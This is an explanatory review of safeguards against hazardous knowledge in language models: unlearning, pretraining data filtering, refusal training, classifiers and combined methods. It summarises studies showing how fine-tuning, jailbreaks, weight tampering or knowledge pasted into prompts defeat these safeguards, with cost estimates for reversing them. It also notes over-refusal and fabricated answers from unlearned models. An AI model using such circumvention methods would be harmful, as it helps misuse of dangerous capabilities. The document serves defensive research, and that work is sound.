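Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and this can undo either safeguard. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless biology restored most of the accuracy lost to RMU, NPO or DPO. A customer could do the same damage by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit breakers quickly stopped working when a model was fine-tuned on WikiText, a general text collection unrelated to hazardous biology.

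The company still runs the fine-tuned model, so it can screen the uploaded data and keep its classifiers in place. It could also repeat the unlearning after each customer finishes fine-tuning, but that would require an extra training run per customer, and none of the experiments described here tried it. When customers can fine-tune the model, the evidence doesn't clearly favor either unlearning or refusal training, and it gives the company good reason not to rely on either alone.

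### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without classifiers and train away its refusals. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing (2026)* notes that guard models remain useful in deployment but can't stop people from changing the weights. Unlearning offers little more protection. Che and colleagues reversed most of its effect with a few steps of fine-tuning. Removal is more likely to work if it happens before the model learns the material.

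O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filter first flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list that a language model had drawn from papers on hazardous biology. This flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and a small classifier then decided which of them to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

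O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, well above chance. This makes the earlier prompt-attack results harder to interpret, because an attack could raise a model's score by restoring its test-taking habits instead of its knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest option can't account for the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from RMU, or for the higher scores after tampering. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

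On the second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. With the options visible, circuit breakers lowered accuracy further than filtering did. Among prompt attacks, filtering resisted optimised strings better on average, while circuit breakers were better at resisting prompts containing 16 solved examples. The researchers didn't train any of these models to follow instructions, so the study can't show how filtering compares with refusal training.

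The methods differed much more under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over ten times more than safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

The protection looks less impressive in dollar terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part to get. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This obstacle matters less when the material is in published papers, as much of it was in their experiment.

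How far filtering outperforms unlearning also depends on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford tested removing individual tokens and removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering had a far larger advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much text rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford set their filters to balance the two kinds of error.

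Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by running gradient ascent on medical text between ordinary training steps on a filtered corpus. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would have needed if the corpus had only been filtered. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical articles, so it is still unclear how much harder dangerous tasks would become.

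In their main experiment, Maiwald and colleagues got a less encouraging result for specialised biology models. They trained models to predict protein sequences using data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. Recovering the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters. These models don't process language, so the result has no bearing on jailbreaks, but it shows that someone with the missing data can reverse a filter cheaply.

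For openly released language models, the evidence favours filtering over both unlearning and refusal training, though filtering only makes misuse harder and does not rule it out.

### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot on text that doesn't include the detective novel. The chatbot can't reveal the murderer from memory, but a reader can paste in the last chapter and ask who did it.

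O'Brien and colleagues tested the equivalent for hazardous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set and had another model write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed even then, because circuit breakers interfere with how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from. However, fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every defence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* says that no safeguard both blocks supplied information and survives tampering, and lists this as an unsolved problem.

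The seriousness of this weakness is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a model with web search could find and explain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that human experts search more effectively than non-experts, so a model that lacks the background knowledge may also search less well. Researchers have not yet measured this difference on complex real-world tasks.

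A model can still use knowledge that was removed from it if someone supplies that knowledge in the prompt. This weakness can be an advantage with a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

### Which harms suit each safeguard

To remove knowledge from a model, a developer must be able to describe what to remove. The murderer's name in one novel is easy to describe, and the steps for making a particular pathogen more infectious are at least definite. A general rule against spoiling novels can't be handled this way, because it concerns how the chatbot behaves with any book, including one that a reader has just pasted in. Sasaki and colleagues similarly argue that unlearning harmful content in general assumes someone can list what the model should forget, and that such content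 is too varied to list completely.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for removing propensities. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small part of its training text, so leaving out that part can keep it ignorant, whereas a model needs no rare facts to write an insult or agree to a harmful request. Earlier studies had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models sometimes resisted prompt attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes the same pattern, with filtering working better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

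Refusal suits requests whose harm depends on context or intent, such as those for persuasive articles and a chemical sprayer in the tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Removing the sprayer instructions would also stop the model from helping gardeners. A model trained to refuse can consider what else the user has said, though the user may lie. It can also explain why it is refusing and suggest a safer source.

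Cybersecurity is difficult for both unlearning and refusal training because the knowledge that helps someone break into a system also helps its owner secure it. Unlearning that knowledge would make the model less useful to defenders. Refusing selectively depends on judging the user's purpose, which is hard because requests from attackers and defenders often look the same.

One way around this is to remove knowledge for some users only. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a network. If $E_1$ is the main part of a layer, $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules and $h$ is the layer's input, then the output is

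$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the developer has switched module $i$ on and 0 otherwise. Training on virology text always updates the virology module and updates the rest of the network only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer can then serve the full model to a vaccine laboratory and switch the module off for everyone else.

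On models with up to five billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out, and it resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. But the fine-tuning test was mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What each safeguard costs users

The damage from unlearning falls on subjects close to the target, as the boundary questions in WMDP++ showed. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found the same with a much smaller target. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using fairly simple training data. The original model could answer 44% of questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster. After unlearning with four of the six methods, it could answer none. Some models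 couldn't even answer a question about the letters in the word "Challenger".

When the training data also included harmless questions that shared words, grammar or subject matter with the forbidden ones, the model unlearned with GradDiff scored 45% on harmless questions overall, up from 24% and close to the original model's 51%. The model unlearned with NPO didn't improve. A developer can therefore reduce the loss of boundary knowledge, but only by working out in advance which harmless questions resemble the forbidden ones.

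Unlearned models may also give bad answers where a refusal would have been harmless. When asked about a widely reported incident in a singer's life, Peleg and colleagues' NPO model responded with a fabricated and more damaging one. Filtered models have a similar problem. In an answer to a user, one of Rathi and Radford's models listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A user may believe a fluent invention but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

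Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, which was severe for some of the models in earlier experiments. The user still loses a legitimate answer, but the model keeps the knowledge, so a developer can correct the mistake with further training or give approved users access. If unlearning has actually destroyed the knowledge, the developer has to teach it to the model again. Refusal is therefore more practical for a general assistant, while removal is easier to justify where a wrong release could be catastrophic and few users need the material.

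### Using both

The main reason to combine unlearning with refusal training is that they can fail in different ways. If a disguised request gets past refusal training, the model may still lack the knowledge to answer it. A user could supply that knowledge by pasting in a document, but the model might then refuse to discuss it.

How much it helps to combine removal with refusal depends on how often the same requests defeat both. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests that get past the refusals and $q$ the share for which removal fails. If the failures are independent, an attacker succeeds on a share $pq$ of harmful requests. If they overlap as much as possible, the share is the smaller of $p$ and $q$. With $p$ at 20% and $q$ at 30%, the attacker succeeds on 6% of requests in the first case and 20% in the second, which is no better than refusal alone. Some overlap is likely with unlearning,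 because disguising the wording of a request can defeat both it and refusal training.

A proper test would compare four versions of one model: one with neither safeguard, one with only unlearning, one with only refusal training, and one with both. Researchers would tune the safeguarded versions until they were equally useful and then attack them all with the same effort. A search turned up no study that does this for hazardous knowledge.

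Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, come closest. Their method joins deletion to a refusal through a quantity called free energy. If $z_v$ is the score the model gives to token $v$ as the next word, and $T$ is a positive constant, then

$$E = -T \log \sum_v e^{z_v/T}.$$

Energy is low when the model gives some tokens high scores, which the researchers take as a sign that it has an answer. Training raises the energy on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set. When the model is in use, a separate step checks each reply and replaces it with a refusal if the energy is too high.

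The researchers tested this on facts about fictional authors. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column contains ratings of replies to questions about the forgotten facts.

| Method | Facts erased | Other knowledge kept | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 7.46 | 6.14 |
| DPO | 6.12 | 6.83 | 7.28 |
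| NPO | 6.63 | 6.61 | 1.01 |
| RMU | 6.95 | 6.71 | 0.26 |
| Deletion with refusal | 9.55 | 7.43 | 8.68 |

The combined method erased more of the targeted information than the others while keeping more of the rest, so its advantage didn't come from sacrificing usefulness. RMU scored very low on replies because its output was incoherent. Yang and colleagues count DPO as a deletion method, although other researchers use it for refusal training.

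The combined method was also compared with four refusal-only systems, which leave the weights unchanged and rely on prompt instructions or a separate detector. Usefulness was almost equal, at 7.43 for the combined method and 7.46 for the others. Jailbreaks reduced the share of forbidden questions caught from 78% to 31% for one refusal-only system, but only from 97% to 96% for the best of the four. The combined method caught 100% with and without jailbreaks.

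These results support combining the safeguards, but the jailbreak comparison included no model trained to refuse, and facts about invented authors are probably easier to isolate than knowledge of hazardous biology. Anyone with the weights could also skip the energy check, leaving only the deletion as protection.

Other combinations also look promising. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to their filtered models and found that the combination resisted prompts with solved examples and attacks on activations better than either method alone, with similar general ability. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model filtered by token refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model filtered by document refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

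Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can refuse questions about a removed subject just by recognising that the material is unfamiliar. But the missing knowledge also makes selective refusal harder. Their filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble making such a model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. Rathi and Radford tested these refusals on plain questions, so the results don't show how well removal and refusal together would resist jailbreaks.

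### What developers report

Developers report using refusal training, classifiers and data filtering, often together. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of their training data, and those that keep their weights private can add classifiers on inputs, outputs or activations. Rathi and Radford cite research papers on unlearning but no deployed product that uses it, which is at most weak evidence that developers don't use it.

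O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they checked the result. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a model resembles the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)* describes a model whose developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. The developer then trained a separate safety model with SFT and reinforcement learning, and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. The description of the filter doesn't mention biology or cybersecurity, and the report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

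Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (2026)* shows that hazardous knowledge can remain in a model that a company has assessed for weapons risks. Nova 2.0 Lite answered 71% of WMDP's chemistry questions correctly, compared with 66% and 63% for two earlier Nova models, and Amazon describes its scores as typical of leading language models. Preventing misuse of this knowledge therefore has to depend largely on controlling how the model uses it.

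Developers of specialised biology models more often choose removal. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants and animals. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. Both models have open weights, so a user could easily strip out refusals or classifiers. The dangerous material also belongs to families of viruses that a developer can name and exclude.
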